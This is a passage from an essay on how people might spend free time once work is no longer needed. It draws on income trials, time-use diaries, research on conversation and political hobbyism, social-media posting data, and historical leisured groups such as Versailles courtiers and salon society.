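Participants knew the trials would last only three years. American recipients searched harder for work in the final year, and the gap in employment narrowed as the payments ran out. In Germany, the move from full-time to part-time work peaked mid-trial and faded towards the end. People who expect to need a job again in 2024 have good reason to keep the one they have, so a lifelong payment would probably reduce work more. Some Swedish winners received monthly instalments for decades and responded much like the others, but most of the Swedish players were middle-aged. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that over the rest of their lives, 20-year-old winners give up earnings worth about 17% of their prize, and 60-year-olds only 4%. A dividend that started at 18 would therefore change more working lives than a prize at 49.

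A second difficulty is that the money reached only a few people in a society where nearly everybody else still had to work. If one recipient takes Wednesdays off, her friends are still at the office. If they all had Wednesdays off, they would enjoy the day more, and more people might want one. Employers might also offer shorter weeks that one worker can't get by asking, as many did in Japan and Korea once the law changed for everyone.

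Other effects would work in the opposite direction. If a tenth of care workers in a town quit because they had a dividend, care homes would have to raise pay, which would bring some of those workers back and make care more expensive for customers. In a trial, a recipient can stop work and still hire a cleaner at the old price, because the cleaner didn't get the money.

Wages would matter even more under full automation. In all these studies, an hour of work paid the same after the windfall as before. If machines pushed pay down to a few dollars an hour, people would lose very little income by taking an hour off. Those with a good dividend might then work far less than the trials suggest, except at jobs they enjoyed or where customers wanted a human.

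Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients in the American trial came to value work more than the control group did, and thought worse of people without a job. Some may have kept working because of what their neighbours would think. If a whole town lived on dividends, people might judge idleness less harshly, or find other ways to decide who deserves respect.

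## Time diaries: where free hours go as incomes rise

Income trials follow a few hundred people for three years while almost everyone around them keeps working. Time diaries cover whole countries over decades of rising average incomes, so they are better evidence of what a population does with more money and time. But they make it harder to identify causes, because much else changed in those decades, including the entertainment and portable devices available.

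### How a diary turns a day into numbers

The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003. An interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and asks about the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person goes through the day in order and says how long each activity lasted, where it happened and who else was there. Coders then give each activity a single six-digit code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004), which reported the first results, the coding list had 438 categories.

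Because the survey allows only one code per activity, it misses a lot of conversation. People who did two things at once have to say which was the main one, and if they can't, the interviewer records the one they mentioned first. The survey doesn't record the other activity unless it was looking after a child under 13. Suppose a woman argues about the election with her brother over dinner from seven to half past eight, then watches television for two hours while messaging friends. Her diary shows 90 minutes of eating, two hours of television and no socialising.

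The categories also hide contact between people. "Socialising and communicating" covers only face-to-face contact. Coders put texts and video calls under telephone calls, and social media under games and computer use. Making a child's breakfast counts as housework, and watching television with the child as leisure.

Phone use is probably what diaries undercount most. *All by myself* (Pandya, 2026), a study of British diaries for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, compares them with other data on internet use. In those data, 18- to 24-year-olds spent more than six hours a day online in 2025, about three hours more than 18- to 29-year-olds had reported in their 2023 diaries. People pick up their phones while eating or commuting and don't think to mention it, and some may not want to admit how often they do it. Diary figures for screen time are therefore minimums.

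Because the survey asks who was there, the woman's dinner still counts as time with her brother, which the codes alone would miss. This is one reason Rinderknecht and Pastoor (2026), in *Studying Americans' Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data*, consider the survey particularly suitable for research on social life. But someone who talks to a friend on the phone for an hour with nobody else in the room counts as alone.

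### American leisure since 1965

*Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) links five American diary surveys from 1965 to 2003. Its narrowest definition of leisure covers things people do for direct enjoyment, such as entertainment, socialising, exercise and relaxing. Its broadest covers every hour outside paid work and home production, which means chores such as cooking, cleaning and shopping. The broadest definition therefore includes sleep and also childcare, which Aguiar and Hurst don't count as home production. Leisure rose under every definition, by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women.

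The 2006 working paper by Aguiar and Hurst traces the growth in free time among non-retired adults aged 21 to 65 to changes in paid work and home production. In 1965 the average man spent 61 hours a week on the two combined, and the average woman 54. By 2003, after adjusting for changes in age, education and family, men's paid work, including commuting and breaks, had fallen by 11.6 hours a week, while their home production had risen by 3.7. Women's home production had fallen by 11.1 hours and their paid work had risen. Total work fell by almost eight hours a week for both. Paid hours per working-age adult barely changed, so nearly all of this decline is invisible in employment statistics alone.

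People with little education gained the most leisure. In 1965 they had about as much as the highly educated, but by 2003 they had clearly more, while their pay had fallen further behind. Aguiar and Hurst point out that this, like the long hours of the best paid, is hard to explain by income and substitution effects alone.

Since then the gap in leisure has stopped growing. People aged 25 and over with only a high school diploma had 64 minutes more leisure a day than college graduates in 2003 and 65 minutes more in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). People who never finished high school lost 44 minutes of leisure a day over the same period, though they still have more than college graduates. These figures include retired people, who have more leisure and, on average, less schooling, so part of the gap reflects age.

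### The American day in 2003 and 2025

The averages below cover everyone aged 15 and over, including people who didn't do the activity at all on the day in question.

| Minutes per day | 2003 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, including commuting | 221 | 199 | −22 |
| Sleep | 514 | 542 | +28 |
| All leisure and sport | 307 | 310 | +3 |
| Television | 154 | 157 | +3 |
| Games and computer use for leisure | 18 | 37 | +19 |
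| Face-to-face socialising | 47 | 35 | −12 |
| Reading | 22 | 16 | −6 |
| Sport and exercise | 18 | 20 | +2 |
| Caring for people in the household | 33 | 29 | −4 |
| Caring for people outside the household | 17 | 9 | −8 |
| Volunteering | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The survey had about 21,000 respondents in 2003 but only 6,100 in 2025, so changes of a minute or two may be due to chance. A government shutdown also left a gap in the 2025 diaries from 30 September to 11 November. The 2003 survey did not cover Thanksgiving and Christmas, when many people visit their families, so socialising has probably fallen slightly more than the table shows.

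Americans worked less in 2025 than in 2003, mostly because fewer of them worked on any given day. In both years, full-time workers put in 8.1 hours on the days they worked. Sleep rose by as much as paid work fell. Leisure as a whole hardly changed, and television still takes up half of it. Time spent on games and computer use doubled, while time spent socialising fell by a quarter. The share of people who socialised on an average day fell from 40% to 30%.

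### Whether richer societies spend more time together

If rising incomes made people want one another's company more, diaries should show time with others going up. A formula in Aguiar and Hurst's working paper helps to show when to expect this. It describes anything that people make from a mixture of their own time and things they buy, such as a meal:

time spent = δ / (1 + w^(σ − 1))

Here δ measures how much people care about the result, w is the quantity of goods that an hour's pay buys, and σ measures how easily purchases can replace time. Suppose w doubles from 1 to 2. If σ is 2, as it might be for everyday cooking, the time spent on the activity falls by a third because people buy ready meals instead. If σ is 0.5, the time rises by 17%. Seeing friends should fit the second case, since people can buy better food for a dinner party but can't pay somebody else to enjoy the company for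 them.

Housework changed as the formula predicts for things that money can replace, but time spent in company did not. In *A twenty-first century of solitude?*, Atalay (2024) analysed 227,000 American time diaries from 2003 to 2022, covering the roughly 11 hours a day left after work, sleep and washing. Time with people from other households fell from 21.9% of these hours to 14.3%, or from about two and a half hours a day to just over an hour and a half. Time alone rose from 43.5% to 49.7%, mostly before the pandemic, and time with people from the same household changed little. The population aged and became more diverse over this period, but time alone still rose by 4.8 points after adjusting for age, sex and race.

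Time with friends fell the most. Neal Caren used the same survey up to 2024 and found a drop of more than half since 2003, according to the abstract that Cowen (2026) quotes in *The End of Friday Nights with Friends*. Friday night was once one of the social peaks of the week and now looks like an ordinary weeknight. Caren also found that the mix of social activities had stayed the same, so people haven't replaced nights out with some other way of meeting.

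One explanation is that the formula holds tastes and alternatives fixed, while the alternatives to company improved greatly. A person with a free evening in 2003 could watch whatever was on television or a rented film. By 2025 the same person had an almost unlimited supply of video and games, as well as messages from friends. This explanation applies Trammell's argument about new products to time instead of money. The diaries can't prove it, because they don't show what people would have done without the new options. Atalay also finds that a substantial rise in time alone remains after allowing for more socialising online.

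Evidence from Europe points mostly the same way. Onward, a British think tank, analysed diaries going back to 1974 and found that Britons now spend less time seeing friends, eating at restaurants, going out, exercising and volunteering (New Statesman, 2023). Atalay cites research that found that Finnish adults are socialising less too.

In Pandya's British figures, time spent alone rose among young adults and fell among older people between 2014–15 and 2023. Men aged 18 to 29 went from about four and a half waking hours alone a day to six and a half, and women of that age spent an hour and a half more alone. Paid work done alone, much of it at home, accounts for more of the rise than any other activity. Women over 60 and men over 70 spent 1 to 1.5 hours less alone, and people over 60 spent about an hour more on leisure with others.

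Older Britons are the strongest evidence in these diaries that richer people seek company. Pandya points out that they are richer than earlier generations of old people, while young adults have made weaker financial progress than their predecessors and may find it harder to pay for a social life. But among Americans over 65, face-to-face socialising fell from about 45 minutes a day in 2003 to 33 minutes in 2025. The measures differ, since the British one counts any leisure with somebody else present, including watching television with a spouse. Even so, growing richer in old age evidently doesn't guarantee more socialising.

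All these countries were already rich when their surveys began, so the trends can't show how much time people spent together when incomes were a tenth of today's, or how people in poor countries compare.

### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Within the United States, people with more money spend less time alone. In 2022 adults in the top third by household income spent 43.9% of Atalay's 11 hours alone, compared with 54.8% in the bottom third. The difference is entirely in time spent with members of their own household. Both groups spent about 22% of the time with people from other households in 2003, and about 14% in 2022. A couple with two wages has a higher household income than a person living alone, so in many cases people may have a higher household income because they live with someone.

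There is a similar divide by education. After adjusting for age, employment and other characteristics, Atalay finds that time alone rose by 7.2 points among people with no college education and 1.7 points among graduates. People also reported feeling less happy doing an activity alone than doing it in company. Atalay calculates that the extra rise in time alone among the less educated is associated with a loss of wellbeing equal to that from a 10–20% cut in household income, but warns that these are correlations. If the estimate is roughly right, many people are spending more time in a way they enjoy less, and a preference for solitude does not explain the trend well.

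Comparing full-time workers by their own pay removes much of the confusion over household size. In 2025 the best-paid quarter, who earned at least $2,021 a week, had 3.7 hours of leisure a day, and the worst-paid quarter had 4.2. The best paid spent more time exercising (22 minutes a day against 13) and less on games and computer use (22 minutes against 39), but both groups spent 13% of their leisure socialising.

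The very rich show the same pattern. In *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues compared affluent people with the general population in two Dutch studies, the first with 863 affluent people and 1,232 others, the second with 690 and 306. Millionaires worked as much as everyone else. Pulse Live reports that both groups spent about 46% of their time on leisure, but millionaires spent 22% on active leisure, compared with 15.7% for the general population. Passive leisure, such as resting and watching television, took 24.3% of millionaires' time and 30.2% of other people's, according to Business Insider. If these percentages refer to a 16-hour waking day, millionaires spent about an hour more a day on active leisure.

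Active leisure includes socialising and looking after close relationships, but also prayer, hobbies, exercise and volunteering. A solitary run counts the same as a visit to a friend, so the result shows that rich people are less passive but not whether they are more sociable. Energetic people may also be more likely to become rich. PsyPost's *Millionaires are happier in part because they engage in less passive and more active leisure activities* reports another suggestion from Smeets and colleagues, that wealthy people may come home from work less tired. This would be consistent with millionaires having more control over their jobs. The equal hours matter most for the question of who would stop working, since many of these people could presumably have afforded to work less.

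### Parents' time with children

Care needs separate figures from socialising because a parent who gets up at 3 a.m. to look after a child hasn't chosen to spend free time that way. Aguiar and Hurst also kept care separate because people can pay others to do only some of it. Parents pay nurseries for part of the day, but hardly anyone pays others to bring up their children completely.

Aguiar and Hurst suspect that a change of survey produced most of the surge in childcare that American time diaries recorded around the turn of the century. Working women reported 2.6 more hours of childcare a week in 2003 than in 1993, after almost no change between 1965 and 1993, but the designers of the new survey had made a point of measuring time with children. Aguiar and Hurst checked the increase against diaries kept by children in 1997 and 2002, which recorded when a parent was taking part in an activity.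 In those diaries, the time parents spent taking part rose by at most half an hour a week.

The American Time Use Survey has measured childcare in much the same way since 2003, so its later figures are easier to trust. Men living with a child under six spent 1.2 hours a day on childcare in 2003 and 1.7 hours in 2025. For women in such households, the time rose from 2.7 hours to 2.8. Where the youngest child was between 6 and 17, the average rose only from 45 minutes to 47.

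Men with young children are therefore doing substantially more unpaid relational work. But across the whole population, time spent caring for children at home fell from 25 minutes a day to 22, because fewer adults live with children. Americans spent a total of 105 minutes a day in 2003 and 80 minutes in 2025 on socialising, volunteering and every kind of care in the table. This total leaves out meals and phone calls, and the number of children people have depends on much besides how they like to spend their time. Still, Americans did not spend more of their day on unpaid relational labour as the country grew richer over these two decades.

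### A week of weekends

Almost everyone who fills in a diary lives among people with jobs, but two comparisons within the 2025 survey give a rough idea of what might happen if that changed.

People without a job had two and a half hours more leisure a day than people with one. They spent 64% of the extra time watching television and 4% socialising. Many of them are old or ill, and most of their working friends are busy during the day, so their use of time is weak evidence of what healthy people would do if they were all free at the same time.

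Weekends and holidays come closer to that situation. Full-time workers have 2.8 hours more leisure on those days than on weekdays, and they spend 22% of the extra time socialising and 44% watching television. Free time seems to become more sociable when other people have it too.

If full-time workers spent every day as they now spend weekend days, they would socialise face to face for 6.7 hours a week, up from 3.7, and watch television for 19.5. People without a job now socialise for about 4.6 hours and watch television for 25. The figures for a society without necessary work could fall outside these ranges. People save visits for the weekend and might spread the same number over seven free days. Or they might use the time to build friendships that a working week leaves no room for, look after more children, or argue with strangers on their phones, which the diaries would put in the same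 category as playing solitaire.

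## Talk, politics and public opinion as a use of free time

Time diaries don't record what people talk about. To test the claim that free people turn to exchanging opinions, we need to know what people say to one another and how many speak in public rather than listen.

### Talk after work

*Embers of society* (Wiessner, 2014) is one of the few studies to compare talk in working hours with talk in free hours. It covers the Ju/'hoansi, or !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. According to HuffPost's *Did Fire Spark Storytelling?*, Wiessner used notes she had made in the 1970s on 174 conversations, 122 by day and 52 at night. She argues that firelight added hours in which company did not compete with getting food. The night conversations are therefore the closest thing in her notes to talk in free time. The University of Utah's press release, *Firelight talk of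 the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014), gives the main results.

| Share of conversations | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, criticism and gossip | 34% | 7% |
| Economic matters, such as hunting for dinner | 31% | 4% |
| Stories | 6% | 81% |

During the day, people complained and gossiped, which kept one another's behaviour in check. At night they told stories about past hunts, fights over meat, extramarital affairs and truck breakdowns. Telling a story about an affair also means judging the people in it, so people still expressed opinions at night, but most of the open criticism took place during the working day. Wiessner calls the study exploratory. She had taken the notes for another purpose and counted only conversations between five or more people, so she missed whatever couples said in private.

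Most everyday talk in richer societies is also about people. Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan (1997), in *Human conversational behavior*, listened to 45 conversations in public places, noted the topic every 30 seconds, and found that people spent about two thirds of the time on social matters. More than three quarters of the conversations were between students in two university cafeterias.

In *How much conversation content is actually social*, Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 535 informal Polish conversations, including private ones, and found that about 85% of the content was social. This figure covers only the lines that two coders, working separately, classified the same way, a little over 70% of the total. Depending on how the disputed lines are counted, the share could be from about 60% to 90%. It also depends on the definition of "social". Szala and colleagues counted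 any remark about a person, including remarks about oneself, but in an earlier study that left out personal experiences, they found 50.9%.

The Polish study has no category for politics. An argument about tax rates would count as non-social, along with all talk about cars, recipes and the weather. Non-social talk made up 14% of men's words and 9% of women's. General remarks about people the speakers would never meet, such as the Pope, made up another 6% for men and 1.5% for women. So people spend much of their conversation judging others, but mostly people they know, and public affairs take up a modest share.

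### Hanson's forager conjecture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that wealth makes people want to talk about public affairs. *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, restates an idea he first explored in 2010. Forager bands, he argues, had no permanent rulers and settled problems by gossiping until they agreed, but farming forced people to accept hierarchy. As people become richer and safer, they can return to habits that feel more natural. Hanson thinks today's elites therefore discuss the world's problems as if they were sitting around a campfire, and that nearly everyone else wants to join in "to seem like elites".

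Hanson tested this by asking three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each as a move towards forager habits, farmer habits, or neither. Of the changes that the models could classify in the last century, 89% were towards forager habits. The share was 59% and 65% in the two centuries before, and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

This is weak evidence, because the same models chose the changes and judged them, and their training data probably includes the books that Hanson's idea comes from. The label "forager" can also cover anything from equality to playfulness. One commenter on the post asked how anybody knows that people lived as equals more than 12,000 years ago.

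Even if the 89% figure is right, it measures attitudes, not how people spend their time. Wiessner's notes also fit the conjecture badly. The talk most like Hanson's campfire politics, in which people criticised one another to keep the group in order, took place mostly by day, and when the Ju/'hoansi had time to themselves, they entertained each other.

Hanson told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018) that conversation is more plausibly about showing off than about passing on information. This view leads to a more testable prediction, that people with free time would want to speak in public and wouldn't be satisfied with following what others say.

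### Politics as a hobby

Some people already give politics as much time as a part-time job. In *Politics is for Power, Not Consumption*, the political scientist Hersh reports a 2018 survey in which a third of Americans said they spent two hours or more a day on politics. Four in five of these people, or about 27% of all adults, spent none of that time on organised work such as volunteering. They followed the news, posted, argued and complained to friends and family. Hersh calls this political hobbyism.

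The two hours are people's own estimates and are probably too high. Even if the other two-thirds of adults spent no time on politics, the average would be 40 minutes a day, more than the 35 minutes that Americans spent socialising face to face in the 2025 diaries. The average could be that high only if a good deal of television and background listening counts as politics.

Political hobbyists don't seem to lack free time. In a survey described in Publishers Weekly's review of Hersh's book *Politics Is for Power*, most of the 1,000 respondents said they had no time to volunteer for a political organisation, yet more than half spent an hour or more a day reading about politics. Given another free hour, many of them might read more. Hersh also wrote in The Atlantic that white respondents reported spending more time on politics than Black and Latino respondents, who were twice as likely to spend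 some of that time volunteering.

People who follow politics for its own sake come closer to Aristotle's idea of leisure than political organisers do, though Hersh considers this hobbyism a failure because it changes nothing.

Posts about the Los Angeles fires provide a newer test of whether commentary and action go together. In *Place and Political Behavior Online during the Los Angeles Blaze* (2026), 22% of users who posted political commentary also posted about taking part, compared with 39% of those who didn't. But people who posted about what caused the fires were more likely than others to post about taking part (52% against 26%), so having an opinion doesn't always replace doing something. The study counts only posts, so it may miss people who helped without posting about it.

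Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,393 American adults in the second half of 2025 for *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, the most detailed recent picture of who takes part. They sorted people into four groups based on 19 questions.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers | 9% | Active in everything, including campaigns and contacting officials |
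| Connectors | 28% | Join groups, give to charity and attend services, but do little in politics |
| Spectators | 31% | Follow the news closely but rarely take part |
| Outsiders | 31% | Do little of any of this |

Mobilizers are richer and better educated than average, which supports Hanson's idea that public talk is associated with wealth. Connectors are also richer and better educated than average, but they prefer community life to politics, and they outnumber Mobilizers three to one. Spectators are the youngest group, and 56% of them say they are online almost constantly. They like posts and chat privately about the news, but are much less likely to comment in public.

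Most people over 65 have retired, so comparing age groups gives a rough idea of what more free time might do. Among people over 65, 83% follow national news closely, compared with 64% of adults under 30, and 43% are Connectors, compared with 15%. But about a quarter of every age group posts or comments publicly on the news, and older people volunteer slightly less than young ones. Some of the differences reflect generational habits and health. Still, retirement seems to come with more attention to the news and more community life, but no more public comment.

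### Who posts and who reads

Even before the recent decline in political posting, only 9% of U.S. social media users said they often posted about political or social issues, according to Pew Research Center's survey *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*.

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) provides the best evidence of a fall, using large surveys of American citizens from 2020 and 2024. The share of people using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among people over 65 and 7 points among people under 30. People also posted less about politics on Facebook and Twitter (now X).

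Those who kept posting were the most partisan. Törnberg measures partisanship as the difference between a person's ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100, so somebody who gives the Democrats 90 and the Republicans 10 scores 80. People with high scores posted most in both years, and on X the link was stronger in 2024. The surveys covered posting on only these two platforms, so they miss arguments that moved to TikTok or private group chats. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home during a bitter election.

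Newer surveys mostly point to less posting in 2025 and 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom calls the trend only indicative because it changed its methods. Morning Consult (2025) found that 57% of American users go on social media for entertainment at least daily, but only 33% post that often. Men, millennials and Republicans were the only groups in which people who said they were posting more often outnumbered those who said they were posting less often.

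Movieguide's *More Americans Say They're Posting Less on Social Media* describes a June 2026 survey by Incogni, in which 55% of 1,000 Americans said they posted less than they had five years earlier. Incogni sells privacy services, so it benefits from people worrying about what they share. But more than half of its respondents said that keeping up an online presence "feels like work", which counts against the idea that people would choose to spend their free time on it.

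Time spent on social media has changed less clearly. NewsNation's *Growing number of people spending less time on social media* reports a 10% fall in self-reported use among younger people since a peak in 2022. Verasight's *Two-thirds expect to use social media about as much next year*, a survey from the end of 2025, found that 17% of Americans expected to use it less in 2026 and 14% expected to use it more. People seem to be posting less while reading and watching about as much as before. This counts against Hanson's prediction that free people want to show off in public, though some of this may have moved to smaller groups. Ofcom's interviews suggest that people post less partly because they have become more careful about what they share. 49% now worry that their posts could cause them problems later, up from 43% a year earlier.

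People who never look for political opinions still come across them. More than 80% of political content on Facebook comes from sources that aren't explicitly political, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). News outlets produce 43.7% of political posts, and much of the rest comes from pages about other subjects. So some of the time people spend on entertainment also goes to hearing opinions, which makes any estimate of the time spent on opinion exchange uncertain.

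### Why most people can't have an audience

A few people write most of what appears online, and even fewer get most of the attention. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of Facebook comments, cites work by Gibson in which the most active 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of all comments.

Attention was even more concentrated in a political discussion on X described in *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026). Of 8,148 accounts, the top 81 (1%) received 61.5% of all engagement and the top 815 (10%) received 96.2%, leaving 3.8% for the other 7,333. The average account in the top 1% got about 1,500 times as much engagement as the average account in the bottom 90%.

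Better software could share attention more evenly, but every minute of speaking would still take a minute from each listener. Suppose people spent all their free time either speaking or listening to one another. Then

speaking time = free time / (1 + average audience)

In the 2025 diaries, Americans had 310 minutes of leisure a day. If paid work ended and its 199 minutes became free as well, they would have 509.

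| Average audience | Speaking time per person today (minutes a day) | Speaking time if paid work ended (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 255 |
| 10 | 28 | 46 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These are upper limits, because people also want to watch films, play sport and sit quietly, although they can listen to a podcast while cooking. The end of paid work would raise the total time available for listening by only 64%, however rich people became. Once people are listening for as long as they want to, one speaker can gain an hour of attention only if others lose it. An audience is therefore a positional good, unlike a conversation between two friends, who can take turns.

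In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns suggests a partial solution. Willemyns expects AI to make it cheap to produce things for tiny audiences, so people could compete for status in more separate fields. A junior academic doesn't envy a hedge fund manager, and someone unknown to the public can be famous among fountain pen collectors. But Willemyns also expects each field to have its own stars, so the best pen reviewer would get far more attention than the tenth best. More fields would give more people a chance to come first in something, but they would not create more hours of listening.

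The same limit applies to jobs. According to Pew Research Center's *Email Newsletters as a Source of News* (2026), 7% of American adults, or about 19 million people, paid or gave money to a news newsletter in the past year. If each paid $120 a year, which is probably generous, the total would be about $2.3 billion. That would be enough to pay 23,000 writers $100,000 each, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. If writers' earnings were as unequal as engagement in the discussion on X, the top 230 would get about $6 million each and the bottom 90% about $4,200 each. Advertisers, broadcasters and donors also pay for opinions. But unless people start paying far more for them, most of those who offer opinions will do it for free.

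### What AI does to the market for opinions

Cowen also said, in the Google DeepMind talk where he predicted a delayed leisure dividend, that the return to being an intellectual will fall because AI already knows more than any individual. He said people with an established audience can carry on, since others already care what they think, but newcomers will find it harder to build one. He expects fewer but individually more important intellectuals, supported by companies, religious bodies, rich patrons or spouses, as philosophers were for most of history.

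Cowen expects those who remain to compete on what machines can't copy, such as a life story, a memorable appearance or charisma in a room. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances and written less. His success shows that a famous economist can fill rooms, but he was famous before GPT-4.

The formula above suggests that more talk in person could have a wider effect than Cowen describes. A speaker in a lecture hall might reach 200 people, while a podcast can reach a million. If people came to value attending in person and spent their free time in halls and back rooms, the average audience would shrink and more people would get a turn to speak. If they only wanted to see famous speakers such as Cowen, those speakers would travel more and less famous ones would draw smaller audiences.

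Cowen also expects people to spend much of their lives as citizens debating where legitimate authority lies once AI has become more capable than governments in some respects. He calls this a "growth sector" and expects it to create jobs, because he thinks people won't leave such questions to AI even if it argues better. The debate seems plausible, but the jobs seem less so, since voters already argue about who should govern them and nearly all of them do it unpaid. Governments would probably hire more negotiators and advisers, but the political hobbyists Hersh describes would debate these questions in their free time.

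A gloomier possibility is that machines will crowd people out of public argument, because AI can produce opinions in any quantity at almost no cost. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examined 673,127 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Only 2.5% of the posts were political, but the researchers labelled 42% of those as propaganda. This shows how cheaply AI can supply opinions, but it doesn't show that AI displaces human speakers, since people may hardly read Moltbook.

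The share of reading that goes to human writers will depend on how readers choose. If machines write nine out of every ten opinion pieces available, somebody who reads 20 a day and picks at random will read two by humans on average, while somebody who insists on human writers will read 20. In Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), 52% of British adults who had heard of AI said they would be more likely to trust an article by a human, and 15% said the reverse. But this preference protects human writers only if readers can tell who wrote what, and the experiments with stories and songs suggest that it may be weaker in practice than in surveys.

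AI can also act as the listener in a conversation. In Ofcom's 2026 figures, 54% of British adults use AI tools and 12% of those users have conversations with them, which is about 6% of all adults. Explaining one's views to a chatbot takes up nobody else's time, so it is not limited by human attention. That may be enough for people who mainly want a patient listener, but not for those who want to persuade their neighbours.

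## Groups that already live without needing to work

A few people in the past had enough money and free time to talk all day. Others had to work but got no status from their jobs. Collier, who fears a future in which people have only relationships left, describes three such groups in her essay: French nobles under the monarchy, rich American wives of the 1980s, and Italian Americans in 1950s Boston. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues reviewed research on much larger groups, including retired people, unemployed people and citizens of the Gulf states. Collier's sources are better on what people did all day and whom they kept out, while the reviewed research is better on how people felt about their lives.

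### Versailles and the salons

Collier's account of court life relies mainly on the duc de Saint-Simon, who, according to Petheram's *Gossip or Chronicler?*, came to Versailles in 1691 and left the court in 1723. The nobles around him didn't work for pay. They grew richer by using their connections to win land or a lucrative post, so they spent their days trying to get closer to the king or to somebody he favoured. They went to the theatre to see who else was there. Collier writes that Saint-Simon spent much of his life on disputes about rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain piece of ceremonial headgear in front of dukes.

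Rank even determined who could sit down. As Hensher (2001) explains in *Etiquette to the nth degree*, a duchess could sit on a stool in front of the king or his children. If the most senior person present was a royal grandson, she could sit on a chair with a back and her husband got a stool.

Saint-Simon was a biased witness. According to the London Review of Books' *Saint-Simon, ou le système de la cour*, his father was a favourite of Louis XIII, who made him a duke. A family that had held its title for only one generation had more reason than most to worry about who counted as a duke. Collier accepts that Saint-Simon was an extreme case, but says all the aristocratic memoirs she has read are like his, including those of Catherine the Great, who was far more open-minded. But nobles who preferred hunting to intrigue probably wrote fewer memoirs.

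Collier, relying on the historian Antoine Lilti, argues that the Paris salons don't deserve their better reputation as places where hostesses brought philosophers together to discuss ideas. In *The Kingdom of Politesse*, Lilti uses the list that one hostess, Mme du Deffand, kept of her guests in 1779. Nearly all of the hundred or so people on it belonged to the highest nobility. Only one was a scientist and three were writers, two of whom came just once, to read from their work. Guests ate, gambled, acted in plays and played word games. In conversation they had to be witty and avoid contradicting anyone. When a marshal of France asked a young Polish visitor what foreigners thought of French policy, the visitor praised several Frenchmen instead of only the marshal, who walked out without a word.

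According to Kale's (2006) review of Lilti's French book, salon guests talked a lot about politics, but mostly about rumours and court intrigues, which they passed on as songs, jokes and anecdotes. They were most interested in news about themselves. Collier's claim that their conversation was "overwhelmingly" political gossip is slightly too strong, because talk was only one of their amusements and nobody recorded it. Kale notes that Lilti has to infer what people said from sources such as letters and memoirs.

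Dena Goodman disagrees with Lilti and argues that the salons were serious intellectual institutions run by women. A hostile review of Lilti's book, also titled *The World of the Salons*, accuses him of taking quotations out of context. Lilti cites a letter in which the maréchal de Richelieu reminds an actress to respect the superior members of her "society", and reads this as a rule of salon life. The reviewer points out that the "society" was her theatre company and that Richelieu, who was in charge of the royal theatres, was writing to her on business. Lilti's evidence is therefore stronger on who attended the salons than on how people talked there.

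Salon hosts also paid people for their company, much as Imas expects rich people to do in future. Writers supplied verses, plays and funny stories, and Mme Geoffrin, another hostess, gave some of them money and even lifelong incomes. One of them was the mathematician d'Alembert. In a story that Lilti admits may not be true, a doctor arrived at a salon, greeted the hostess and two other guests with elaborate respect, then said only "Hello, Monsieur" to d'Alembert. D'Alembert also wrote complaints about how little high society thought of writers. If the relational sector depends on a few rich buyers, its workers may earn good incomes without being treated as equals.

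### Rich wives and their charity boards

Collier's second case comes from *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), for which the sociologist Susan Ostrander interviewed rich women in one region of the United States. Only one of them had a job. The others had grown up without expecting to need one, and their husbands worked, if only at managing the family's money. The women entertained, supported their husbands, and tried to make sure their children married within their class. This left them a lot of time, which they mostly spent volunteering.

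They used "volunteering" to mean sitting on the boards of operas, orchestras, hospitals and charities, and asking other rich people for money. Most of them enjoyed it, because it gave them responsibilities they lacked the qualifications to get in a paid job, or because they could fit it around their families. About a third disliked it but did it anyway because their social circle expected it. They all felt they had to justify their position by giving something back, but Collier reports that none of them cared much about results. One admitted, blushing, that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". Her blush suggests that she cared about being useful, or at least about looking useful.

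These boards were also a way to keep control, as many of the women didn't want the paid managers or the people the charities served to have too much say. Later research by Francie Ostrower on two opera companies and two museums suggests that this had partly changed by 2002. The trustees wanted more cultural diversity and welcomed people with business experience, but still recruited only wealthy members, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Trustees of Culture*. These organisations depend on large gifts from their trustees, so they had a financial reason to choose rich people, apart from any snobbery.

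Ostrander's women did not need a wage, but they had plenty of unpaid relational labour to do in putting on charity events. *Sociability, work, and gender*, based on fieldwork in a breast cancer awareness organisation, calls such work "sociability work" and argues that sociologists have generally overlooked it. According to the publisher of Ostrander's book, Ostrander also concluded that most of the women were subservient to their husbands despite their money and social power.

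### Boston's West End

Collier's third group, the Italian Americans of Boston's West End, did need to work. Herbert Gans, a sociologist and city planner, lived in the West End from October 1957 to May 1958, just before the city began to demolish 48 acres of it (The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*). He wrote about the group in *The Urban Villagers* (1962). Most of the men had insecure, low-skilled manual jobs. They worked as much as they had to and neither expected nor wanted a career.

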